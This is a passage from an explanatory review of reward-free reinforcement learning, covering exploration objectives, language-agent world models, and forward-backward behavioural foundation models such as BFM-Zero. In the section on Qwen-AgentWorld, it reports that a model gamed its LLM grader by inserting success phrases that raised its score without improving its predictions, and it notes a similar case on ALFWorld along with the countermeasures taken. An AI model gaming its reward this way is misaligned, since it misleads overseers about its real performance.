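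The curious agents started from random places and could go anywhere in town. The reward for the comparison agents depended on progress along a route, and fine-tuning used four fixed routes, so those agents may have seen less of the town. If so, some of the curious agents' advantage in the new town would come from more varied data rather than the absence of a task reward. The simulation also had only two small towns and nine combinations of steering and throttle, with no brakes.

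### Keeping a policy that still explores

In these driving and game experiments, an agent can learn a new task largely from its recordings, provided someone can score them. That isn't always possible. For example, if a robot is looking for a spot with good radio reception, a record of where it has been won't help unless it measured the signal at the time, so it has to go back and measure it. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, therefore train a policy that is still good at exploring when the task begins.

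Their method, ROVER, spreads the policy's occupancy as widely as possible. In a finite environment it minimises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d^\pi(x)^2,$$

where $d^\pi(x)$ is the policy's occupancy of state $x$, with earlier steps counting for more. This sum is the probability that two independent draws from the occupancy give the same state. In a flat with 16 places to stand, it is 1/16, or 0.0625, if the robot divides its time evenly. If the robot spends half its time in one place and divides the rest evenly, the sum rises to 0.27. For images, ROVER learns how similar two states are and penalises time spent in similar ones.

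ROVER calculates occupancy from a learned model of the dynamics. Where data are missing, the model predicts almost no occupancy, which counts as an excellent result because the method minimises a sum of squares. Pratticò and colleagues add an artificial state that absorbs the missing occupancy and carries a penalty. Without this state, the policy kept exploring new rooms and losing the old ones in a deliberately harsh test where the model forgot old data.

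Other methods often explore most of an environment during training but end with a policy that doesn't cover it. RND, for example, gives little reward for visiting a room once its images become predictable. In a U-shaped maze, Pratticò and colleagues trained each method for 250,000 steps and measured how much of the maze its final policy visited. With images as input, ROVER covered 81 per cent and RND 24 per cent. Purely random actions covered 76 per cent, slightly less than ROVER but more than any other method. Measuring only the final policy puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because they may have collected good data during training even if their final policies explore poorly.

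In larger grid worlds, the number of pretraining steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. ROVER needed about 2,800 steps for 43 states and 10,800 for 153, or between 63 and 74 steps for each possible goal location. Agents that started with ROVER's policy then found distant goals faster than agents that started from scratch, but the two groups did not have equal experience because only the first had pretraining.

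The advantage largely disappeared when the task reward rose as the agent approached the goal. With this reward, an agent given exact information about its state learned no faster starting from ROVER's policy than starting from scratch. An agent given images still learned faster starting from ROVER's policy, probably because pretraining had taught it how to interpret them.

### Planning from recordings

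An agent can use reward-free recordings to learn a policy directly, or to learn a world model and plan with it. Sobal and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on navigation tasks, training both on the same recordings and varying the quality and diversity of that data.

Methods that directly learned a policy benefited most from large amounts of good data. Planning with a learned latent model needed less data, coped better with recordings of poor behaviour, and generalised better to layouts the agent had never seen. It was about as good as the leading alternatives at combining parts of different recordings into a new route. The results support separating knowledge of the world from the choice of action, at least for navigation. The drawback is that a planner has to search for good actions while operating, which a trained policy does not need to do.

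However, the best recordings to learn from depend on the learning method. Pratticò and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on recordings from ROVER and five other ways of exploring. With one algorithm, which avoids actions that the data don't support, only ROVER's recordings produced a policy that could reach the most distant room. With the other, recordings from a skill-discovery method did better for distant goals.

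### Thirteen agents on a virtual island

*Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study by Isola and colleagues, measured what thirteen AI agents had learned on the island. The agents became better at tasks after thirty hours of free play. Press reports such as Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) covered the study.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and nothing they did changed the language model. Each hour, the island returned to its original condition and the agent's conversation restarted. The agent kept only its files, including a log of events and notes about how the island worked. These notes served as a world model in plain English that the researchers could read and edit.

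After thirty hours, each agent got one hour for each of four tasks. The comparison group was thirteen newcomers, identical agents with empty notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with only two of the newcomers. The experienced agents were also more likely to land a block on the highest point without climbing. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

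Editing the notes showed that they caused at least some of these gains. Throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks, and when the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's files, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know. Without its notes on this trick, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point.

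The notes could also do harm. One agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Erasing this note improved the agent's towers. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and never got onto one during its thirty hours or in the tests.

The newcomers had no experience of the island before the tests, so the study shows that free exploration is better than no exploration. It doesn't show that thirty hours of play is better than the same amount of practice at building towers, because no group was given that practice. The starting files also described the agents as curious and easily bored, which pushes them towards exploring even though it isn't a reward. According to Begeek, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu was impressed but thought there was still too little evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

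### Language agents rewarded for accurate predictions

Other researchers train language models to predict the results of their own actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent finds and moves objects, and τ²-Bench, where it handles customer-service requests. The model reads what has happened so far and an action, then writes a prediction of what comes next. A separate model turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if the lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

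This method uses no task reward, but it does reward accurate predictions, which is almost the opposite of a curiosity reward based on prediction error. The data come from an earlier stage and the reward affects only the predictions, so an agent cannot increase its accuracy by choosing to look only at an empty wall.

However, the untrained model collected the data while attempting the benchmark's training tasks, so the data still depended on goals. The model received no information about whether its attempts succeeded, but it was given the tasks, which the two-phase protocol does not allow.

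Learning to predict the effects of actions made the models better at acting. Their average score rose from 13.0 to 32.6 on ALFWorld and from 31.9 to 38.8 on τ²-Bench. A control group with the same data and training budget was rewarded only for writing predictions in the right format. It scored 15.1 and 32.2, so most of the improvement came from learning what actions do. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the study.

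The task reward remained far more effective on ALFWorld, where training on success alone gave a score of 81.0. Learning to predict first and then training on success raised the score to 87.9 on ALFWorld, and from 38.0 to 43.7 on τ²-Bench. The combined method included an extra stage of training, which could account for some of the improvement. However, models that first learned to reproduce the results word for word, using the same data, reached only 80.4 on ALFWorld after training on success, so extra training on the recordings is not enough by itself. On τ²-Bench they reached 40.3, so the extra training may explain some of the gain there.

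The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale, with more than ten million recorded interactions from terminals, search engines, phones and four other kinds of environment. The model first learns to continue these recordings, then to reason about what will happen next, and finally trains on a reward for accurate predictions. Another language model grades each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. This grade makes up 90 per cent of the reward, and automatic checks determine the rest.

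The model learned to exploit the grader by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its grade without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the Qwen Team used the automatic checks as an anchor, required exact matches where the result is fixed, and showed the grader only the prediction itself. The smaller study had a similar problem. When a language model gave partial credit for predictions on ALFWorld, the trained agent scored 3.6, worse than with no training. An agent can therefore exploit a reward for prediction like any other reward, although predictions have the advantage that they can be checked against what happened.

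The Qwen Team reports that this training, used as a warm-up, improves later performance on seven agent benchmarks. Agents can also practise inside the model, and combining this practice with training in real environments gives better results than training in real environments alone. The warm-up supplies a great deal of experience, so a fair comparison would need an agent that learned from the same recordings in some other way.

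## Policies prepared in advance for any reward

A Dreamer agent has to train a new policy in its world model for every new task, and a planner has to search for good actions while it operates. An agent can instead do most of this work before anyone supplies a reward, by learning a large family of policies and a summary of where each one leads. Once the reward arrives, it only has to work out which policy to use. Researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

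### Successor features

A policy's occupancy gives its value for any reward, but no agent can store a separate number for every possible camera image. Successor features are a shorter summary. Each state $s$ has a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less:

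$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top z$, where $z$ is the list of weights. The value of the action is then the same weighted sum of its successor features, $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z$. Peter Dayan published a version of this idea for individual states in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017.

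For the household robot, two features could record whether it is in the kitchen and whether it is in the dining room. Over a three-step episode without discounting, pushing the kitchen door gives successor features of (1.76, 0). Going through the dining room to the kitchen gives (1, 1), and staying in the dining room gives (0, 2). If each step in the kitchen earns one point and each step in the dining room earns half a point, the three policies are worth 1.76, 1.5 and 1 points. If the two rewards are swapped, they are worth 0.88, 1.5 and 2.

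The robot can do these sums without moving. But it cannot evaluate a reward for closing the hall window, because neither feature records the window. It also can only choose among the three policies it already has. Current methods deal with this second problem by training one network that takes $z$ as an input and follows a different policy $\pi_z$ for each $z$. During training, the agent draws $z$ at random and treats $\phi(s)^\top z$ as its reward, so it practises many tasks without an external reward. These methods still cannot evaluate rewards that depend on something the features leave out, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

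### Forward-backward representations

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a way to learn the features and the policies together in 2021. Their method starts from the successor measure $M(s' \mid s,a)$, the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It splits this quantity into two lists of $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

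The forward list $F$ describes where policy $\pi_z$ leads from here, the backward list $B$ describes a state as a destination, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from $s'$. As with occupancy, weighting the expected visits by the rewards gives the value of an action:

$$\sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \underbrace{\sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s')}_{z_r}.$$

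The agent uses the reward only to compute the task code $z_r$, a list of numbers equal to the average of $r(s)B(s)$ over the data. It computes $z_r$ once and then always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$.

Learning $F$ and $B$ requires no reward. The expected visits to $s'$ equal the chance that the next state is $s'$ plus the discounted visits expected from the next state onwards. This is a Bellman equation with "being in $s'$" in place of the reward, and recorded transitions are enough to train $F$ and $B$ on it.

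Suppose an environment has three states, which appear equally often in the data. Their backward lists are $B = (1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If the states' rewards are (0, 1, 0), in the same order, the task code is $z = (0, 1/3)$. If the rewards are (1, 0, 1), the task code is $z = (2/3, 1/3)$.

Let $F$ be (3, 1) for one action and (1, 4) for another. Under the first reward, the actions are worth 1/3 and 4/3, so the agent prefers the second. Under the other reward, they are worth 7/3 and 2, so it prefers the first. Multiplying out $F^\top B\rho$ shows the expected visits behind these values:

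| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Action 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

Action 1 leads to 1/3 of a visit to state 2, which is that action's value when only state 2 earns a point. The rows have different totals, which can happen if the episode tends to end sooner after action 1. The example holds $F$ fixed to keep the arithmetic short. In a real model $F$ also depends on $z$, because changing the task code changes the policy and therefore the states visited after the first action.

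Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) restate Touati and Ollivier's guarantee in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. If the split into $F$ and $B$ is exact for every $z$, and every policy takes the best action for its own $z$, then the policy for $z_r$ is optimal for any bounded reward $r$. They also point out that some goals cannot be expressed as rewards, such as taking two actions equally often. Under any reward, either one action scores higher or both score the same, so the method may return a policy that always takes the same one. ROVER's goal of even coverage is of this kind. To handle such goals, they train policies with an added reward for randomness, then search among them for one that meets the goal.

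The two conditions of the guarantee also depend on each other. Each policy chooses actions according to $F$, and $F$ has to describe where that same policy leads, so a change in one makes the other out of date. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the standard argument for convergence fails here, so it is unclear whether training settles on the right answer. They avoid this circular dependence by learning $F$ only for the policy that collected the data, then improving on that policy once for each reward. One round of improvement may not reach the optimum, but the change raised zero-shot performance by 24 per cent on average across ten simulated domains. This suggests that instability hurt the original method more than stopping after one round hurts the new one.

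### A humanoid robot that takes rewards as prompts

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used forward-backward representations to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. They trained the policies in 1,024 parallel simulations for a total of about 192 million steps, or 44 days of movement at 50 steps per second. They varied the simulated robot's mass and the floor's friction, pushed the robot at random and added noise to its sensors so that the policies would also work on the physical robot.

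The training had no task reward, but it did include two other kinds of guidance. The first was 2.4 hours of motion capture, which records how people's bodies move. A second network learned to tell the robot's movements from the human ones, and the robot earned more for movements that looked human. The second was a set of six penalties, for straining a joint against its limit, changing actions abruptly, touching its own body, tilting its feet, rolling its ankles and letting its feet slip. Each policy maximised a weighted sum:

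$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + 0.05\, Q_{\text{human}}(s,a,z) + 0.02\, Q_{\text{penalty}}(s,a,z).$$

Here the two $Q$ terms are the expected future totals of the human-likeness reward and of the penalties, which count as negative.

Without the penalties, scores in simulation hardly changed, but the physical robot became highly unstable. The recordings steered exploration towards the small fraction of possible movements that people find useful. BFM-Zero is therefore reward-free only with respect to the later task. An agent that knew nothing about what people want from a humanoid would have had a much harder problem.

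The user can give the trained robot a task in three ways. For a reward, the robot scores a sample of 400,000 recorded states and averages $r(s)B(s)$ to get the task code. For a pose, the code is $B$ of that pose, which is what the average would give, up to scale, if only that pose earned a reward. For a motion, the robot adds up $B$ over the next few frames and updates the code as it moves. Because the code for a reward is an average, the code for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their codes. The researchers combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, and the robot did both.

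In simulation, Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards for actions such as walking, turning, crouching and lifting the arms. The model scored an average of 221.9 out of a possible 500, about 26 per cent below the 299.3 scored by an idealised version with access to the full state of the simulation and unchanging physics. The gap was much smaller for tracking motions (2.5 per cent) and reaching poses (10.7 per cent). Rewards are harder partly because the task code depends on which states the sample contains. A few attempts at the reward for standing still gave very poor results.

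The physical robot danced, walked, sat down and crouched on request. It stayed upright when kicked, and got up again after someone pulled it to the ground. Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, but the researchers also measured tracking on six motions. The average error was 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in the randomised simulation, or roughly 12 and 9 degrees per joint. They describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians (0.7 degrees) per joint, apparently because they divided by 29, the number of joints. Their measure is the square root of a sum of squares over the joints, so the correct divisor is the square root of 29, which gives a gap of 3.6 degrees.

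In simulation, BFM-Zero had about half the tracking error of GMT, a controller built only for tracking motions, and GMT had used 34 times as many training samples. GMT tracks getting up and other ground movements poorly, which explains a good part of the difference in error. BFM-Zero received no reward for tracking, but tracking still influenced its training because more of its episodes started from motions that it tracked badly.

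When the prepared policy isn't good enough, researchers can search for a better task code without changing the network. The researchers fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original code, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then tried many codes in the simulator, kept the best, and sampled new ones around them. With the resulting code, the robot stood for over 15 seconds. A similar search cut the tracking error for a leap on a floor with different friction by about 29 per cent. Both searches add reward-based learning to a reward-free start, since they use a task score and further simulated experience, and both require a good simulator.

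### Rewards that a short task code cannot tell apart

Two numbers per state are too few to distinguish all rewards in the three-state example. Giving one point for state 3 produces the task code (1/3, 1/3), and so does giving one point each for states 1 and 2. The agent will behave the same way for both rewards, even if the owner wants it to stay out of state 3 in the second case.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400, and one with continuous states needs infinitely many. With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In the example, rewards of $(k, k, -k)$ give a task code of zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero however large $k$ is. If rewards are limited to between 0 and 1, the error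 is bounded, but the agent still confuses the tasks.

The practical question is which rewards a short code loses. According to Li and colleagues, $B$ keeps the features that vary slowly and best summarise how states are connected over long periods. A reward for being in the kitchen should therefore survive better than one for standing on a particular tile. BFM-Zero uses 256 numbers. The researchers also trained versions with other lengths, computing the task codes for rewards from the human recordings:

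| Numbers in the task code | Tracking error (lower is better) | Reward score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 | 214 |
| 128 | 1.05 | 264 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 273 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 307 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 252 |

Longer codes improved tracking throughout, but the reward score dropped at 1,024 numbers. When the researchers searched for better codes on selected tasks, the longest version matched or beat those with 32 and 256 numbers, which showed that it had learned good policies that the averaging formula failed to find.

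Learning better features also lets a short code describe more rewards. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to predict its own summary of the next few states. On its own, this training makes the summaries of different states increasingly alike, which shrinks the set of rewards they can express. The paper's method, RLDP, prevents this by adding a penalty for similar summaries. On 16 simulated control tasks, RLDP averages 586 points, compared with 576 for forward-backward representations and 170 for an untrained encoder. Learning features clearly matters on these tasks, but RLDP does as well as the more complicated forward-backward method.

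*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) predicts further ahead. It has one encoder for the details needed for control, such as joint angles, and another for the features that define tasks, such as the layout of a building. A predictor takes the first encoder's summary, an action and a task code, and estimates the successor features of the policy for that code. The predictor learns from single recorded transitions, using as its target the features of the next state plus its own discounted estimate of the features that follow. In an idealised version, the average error in its values, for any reward of limited size, is at most a constant times the error in its successor measure. An agent can therefore reduce its error for all such rewards without seeing any of them. The proof that TD-JEPA's training does this assumes that every transition is as likely as its reverse.

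In tests on 65 tasks, TD-JEPA outperformed forward-backward representations mainly when the agent worked from images. On control tasks with camera input, TD-JEPA averaged 628.8 out of 1,000 and forward-backward representations averaged 456.2. With direct measurements of the body, the scores were 661.2 and 648.2. On OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, forward-backward representations did slightly better from direct measurements, succeeding 39.0 per cent of the time against 38.0 per cent for TD-JEPA. No method was best on every task, and almost all of them failed almost every time on the hardest mazes and puzzles.

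### What the recordings leave out

All of these methods learn $F$ and $B$ from a particular dataset, without Jin and colleagues' guarantee that the data cover every state that matters. Where there is little data, a policy may choose an action that was never recorded. The estimate for that action is then a guess, and further estimates are computed from it through the Bellman equation.

Jajoo and colleagues argue that RLDP is safer in this respect because its features depend only on recorded actions, not on what some policy would do next. On narrow-coverage recordings from three simulated bodies, RLDP beat the alternatives on five of six tasks. The advantage doesn't seem general, though. OGBench's recordings also have low coverage, and when Bagatella and colleagues tested RLDP on them using direct measurements, it succeeded in 27.1 per cent of attempts, well below the rate for forward-backward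 representations.

Uneven data cause problems even when the agent has seen everything, because the task code is an average over the recordings. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a point that moves around a ring, where most of the recorded positions are near the inner edge. When the researchers assigned rewards in the shape of a square, two circles or a cross, the usual formula fitted the crowded inner region and blurred the rest. Their method, ZOL, uses $F$ and $B$ to calculate how often the policy for a candidate code would visit each recorded state, relative to how often that state appears in the data. It then uses this ratio to estimate the policy's value and improve the code. In the ring, ZOL recovered the correct shapes.

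On 16 standard control tasks, ZOL raised the average score of forward-backward representations from 592.5 to 627.2 without retraining or new experience. On OGBench, the average success rate rose only from 45 to 47 per cent. ZOL evaluates policies only on recorded states, so it cannot help with a task that requires reaching states outside the data.

The choice of data also mattered in BFM-Zero. Task codes computed from human recordings worked better for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while codes computed from the robot's own training experience worked better for crouching and turning on the spot, which the human recordings cover less well. Someone who knows the task can pick the better dataset, but the agent has no general rule for doing so.

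### Picking the wrong policy for the task

Many methods find the task code by ordinary least squares, choosing the $z$ that brings $\phi(s)^\top z$ closest to the true reward on average over the data. The averaging formula for forward-backward representations does the same for suitably rescaled features. In the three-state example, least squares reproduces the rewards (1, 0, 1) exactly but turns (0, 1, 0) into (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3). The agent then acts as though state 3 were better than state 1, although the true reward is 0 in both.

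Such errors don't always matter. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss in value is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward, multiplied by the difference between the states visited under the chosen policy and those visited under the best policy. If the reconstruction still ranks state 2 first and leads to the same behaviour, no value is lost. Least squares doesn't take the ranking into account. If 5 of 1,000 recorded states earn a point, a reconstruction that gives every state zero has a mean squared error of only 0.005, even though it doesn't distinguish those 5 states from the rest.

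Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares code and adjusts it to raise the reconstructed rewards of the best states and lower those of the others, while staying close to the original reconstruction. The adjustment takes about a second and needs no new experience. On OGBench with direct measurements as input, BLS raised the success rate from 32.6 to 45.3 per cent with TD-JEPA's features and from 40.8 to 44.8 per cent with forward-backward representations. It also improved 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid. These gains are large, and BLS leaves the policies unchanged, so a good part of the earlier poor performance came from choosing poorly among the learned policies.

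The same problem explains why longer codes can make results worse. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500, and the success rate with least squares fell from 74.3 to 9.2 per cent. With BLS it fell only from 87.7 to 79.6 per cent. More features let the agent represent more rewards, but they also make it easier to estimate a given reward wrongly.

Adjusting the code after trying out the chosen policy doesn't reliably help. Two methods that do this were given 20 episodes with the task reward on each OGBench task. Across five kinds of features, they succeeded in 20.8 and 27.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 28.7 per cent for plain least squares and 35.1 per cent for BLS. In Asadulaev and colleagues' tests on the 16 control tasks, where rewards are more frequent, the better of the two did improve on the original code. A much longer search can find good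 policies even when rewards are rare. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) ran 200,000 trial episodes to collect many different successful behaviours from one frozen model. Their search did well on sparse-reward tasks where searching directly over network weights made almost no progress.

Tu and colleagues also compared preparing for any reward with preparing only for goals of the form "reach this state". An agent trained only for such goals, using the same kind of features, succeeded in 37.7 per cent of OGBench attempts. The general agent succeeded in 31.1 per cent when it chose its task code by least squares and 39.1 per cent when it used BLS. With BLS, it therefore did at least as well on average as the specialised agent, although the specialised agent remained better at some manipulation tasks.

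When an agent can easily gather experience with the task, it can also start from the prepared policy and train further. Bagatella and colleagues tested this with images on the control tasks where the prepared policies were furthest behind agents trained on the reward. Agents that started from the prepared policy reached the same final performance as agents that started from scratch, with far less data. The encoder often needed no further training, which suggests that in those cases the agent had already learned to interpret its surroundings and mainly had to improve its choice of actions.

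## The argument for exploring unknown domains before setting a reward

World models and prepared policies let people postpone the choice of a goal. Whether they should postpone it in an unknown domain is a separate question, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. In an unknown domain, people often cannot say beforehand what is worth rewarding.
2. A reward fixed early narrows what the agent sees and can mislead it.
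3. Knowledge of the dynamics serves many later goals.
4. The agent can gain that knowledge at an acceptable cost.

The second premise is there to rule out an obvious alternative, which is to start with a provisional reward and correct it later.

### Knowing what to reward

Sometimes people know their goals but have too many for a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Explicit Rewards* (Zhang, 2026) argues that exploring with each task's own reward is inefficient because rewards usually vary between tasks. It recommends broad exploration followed by light training on each goal. In an unfamiliar domain, people may not know which goals are available. When Antonie van Leeuwenhoek looked at lake water through his microscopes in the 1670s, nobody could have offered him a reward for finding microbes because nobody knew they existed.

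However, a reward only has to specify a result, and people often know what result they want before they know how to get it. For example, a reward for landing blocks on high places would have encouraged the mid-jump throw that the virtual island's designers didn't know about.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that nobody has to settle the reward in advance. They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. Rewards would come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's opinion of each action. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could start as a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps walked, which the system would adjust in response to the user's feedback.

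This works if the user can tell that something is wrong and the agent has already collected the data it needs to learn from the corrected reward. An agent that has spent six months raising somebody's step count may have no data on how that person responds to lifting weights. It would have to collect that data after the correction, which Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid. But Silver and Sutton also want agents to build world models and plan with them, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a reward should steer the agent while it gathers data.

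The first premise seems true of a household robot with several owners, or a laboratory instrument that many researchers will use. It is false of a chess program, and of any other system for which everyone agrees from the start on what counts as success.

### When an early reward misleads

Suppose the household robot has to reach a balcony two metres away, on the other side of the study wall, but the only route goes back through the hall, nine metres from the balcony. If its reward rises as it gets closer to the balcony, the robot will stay against the study wall, because taking the route would lower its reward at first. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves programs by repeatedly selecting and varying the best ones, call such an objective deceptive.

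*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested whether evolution could solve a task without selecting for the objective. Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version gave a network a higher score the closer its robot finished to the goal. The other, called novelty search, gave a higher score the further the robot finished from the places where similar robots had finished before. On the harder maze, which had dead ends close to the goal, selecting for closeness produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search did so in 39. Selecting networks at random worked in 4 runs, so selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better than selecting for the objective at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

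This result depended partly on how the experiment was designed. Walls enclosed the maze, so a robot that kept finishing somewhere new would eventually run out of places other than the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, novelty search had endless empty space to explore and did little better than searching for the objective. They also chose to measure novelty by finishing position, which is what success in a maze depends on. Novelty search produces a collection of behaviours, not a model of the maze, so the experiment didn't test whether knowledge gained through exploration can be reused.

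A reward based on the remaining walking distance, rather than straight-line distance, would have led the robots to the goal, but calculating it requires a map of the maze. In an unknown domain, the designer has to choose between a stand-in such as straight-line distance, which may mislead the agent, and a reward only for reaching the goal, which gives the agent no information until it first gets there.

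By contrast, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximising even a simple reward, in a rich enough environment, is enough to produce perception, memory, planning, language and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that earns reward for cleanliness. It has to recognise utensils, remember where they belong and handle them without breaking them. It would also benefit from understanding a conversation about who is about to cook, and might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

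On this view, an early reward can broaden what an agent learns. The agent can also learn from the reward how much of each ability it needs, whereas an agent that practises perception, memory and planning as separate ends cannot prioritise among them. The best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which discovered openings and tactics from a reward that depended only on the result of each game.

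Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about what an agent needs to maximise reward well, and they don't guarantee how much experience that takes. The robots in the maze never got far enough to learn anything from the richness of the task. AlphaZero had the rules of its games, so it never faced unknown dynamics, and it could play itself millions of times. A robot rewarded for its work in the kitchen also has little reason to learn about the balcony.

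Still, keeping a kitchen clean for a year probably involves hundreds of different sub-goals. If so, Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that an agent with a broad enough reward could learn much of what it would learn from free exploration. An agent can also add a novelty bonus to its task reward, so it can keep exploring while it pursues the task. The second premise holds for narrow or deceptive rewards, but in an unknown domain people can't easily tell whether the reward they chose is narrow or deceptive.

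### Whether an agent can know enough to serve later goals

The third premise is most likely to hold in environments small enough to model completely. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent has to keep adapting an approximate solution instead of settling on the best one. They called this the big world hypothesis. An agent that cannot model everything needs a way to choose what to model, and a task reward can provide one, as it does for value-equivalent models.

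*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker that has limited memory and must act well without knowing which of $N$ possible states of the world is the true one. If its memory grows faster than $N$, the smallest loss it can achieve falls to zero. If its memory grows no faster than $N$, it ends up ignoring almost all the states, however it updates its memory. This does little harm when a small share of the states accounts for most of the probability. Otherwise, the decision-maker eventually does worse as $N$ grows, even though its memory is growing too.

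Richens and colleagues recognise a similar limit. Their theorem implies that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Real systems are open and unpredictable, and data about them is scarce, which limits how accurate such a model can be. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents will have to learn partly while acting, at whatever speed the environment allows.

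In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes a way for an agent to decide what to leave out of its world model without using a task reward. The agent learns the model mostly by observation, then acts by searching for actions whose predicted results minimize an objective function. The model predicts an abstract summary of the future, and training allows it to drop details it cannot predict. For example, a model of traffic could keep the positions of the cars and drop the fluttering of the leaves behind them.

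LeCun thinks a reward carries too little information to teach an agent most of what it needs to know. He has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, and learning by prediction to the cake. He also thinks a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

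His design does have goals, expressed as costs. These come partly from drives that the designer builds in, such as avoiding damage, and partly from a learned estimate of future costs. But the costs matter mainly when the agent plans, and the agent learns most of what it knows about the world through prediction.

This approach is weak because predictability is a poor guide to importance. Wallpaper is predictable but almost never matters. A smoke alarm goes off without warning, so a model that drops whatever it can't predict might drop the alarm too. LeCun's method helps with noise, but it doesn't help an agent with limited memory choose which of the many predictable things to remember.

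An intrinsic objective is another possible answer to the big world hypothesis, besides an outside reward. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a program running inside the world it is trying to learn about. That world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. Their proposed objective, interactivity, is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. The agent has to divide its limited capacity between complexity and predictability, and does worse if it ever stops learning.

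This shows that an agent can direct its own learning within its limits, but not that it will learn anything its owner later needs. In the researchers' experiments, deep nonlinear networks, which most current AI systems use, also struggled to sustain interactivity.

The big world hypothesis rules out the strongest version of the third premise, that one model can serve every possible goal, but not the weaker version, that a partial model can serve many. Many household chores, for example, depend on the same facts about doors, objects and people. Learning from a reward has the same limitation as a partial model, since the robot learns what matters for one goal and may discard what the next one requires. An owner who can give even a rough idea of the likely chores helps the robot choose what to remember.

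### Whether exploration costs too much

In the worst case, an agent without a goal may need $S$ times as many episodes as one with a goal. In Craftax, the best agent without a goal reached only about half the score of the agent trained on the task. Outside a simulation, every step of exploration takes time and causes wear, and a few steps may break something.

Defenders can reply that the worst case assumes an agent that starts with no knowledge, which is rarely necessary. LeCun expects agents to learn most of their world model by watching, which requires no actions. But an agent that learns from recordings can be wrong about what its own actions will do. Suppose the people in a recording push the kitchen door only in dry weather, when it never sticks. The door opens every time in the recording, but a robot that pushes it in all weathers will succeed only eight times in ten. Statisticians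 call this confounding, and the robot can correct for it by pushing the door itself on randomly chosen days.

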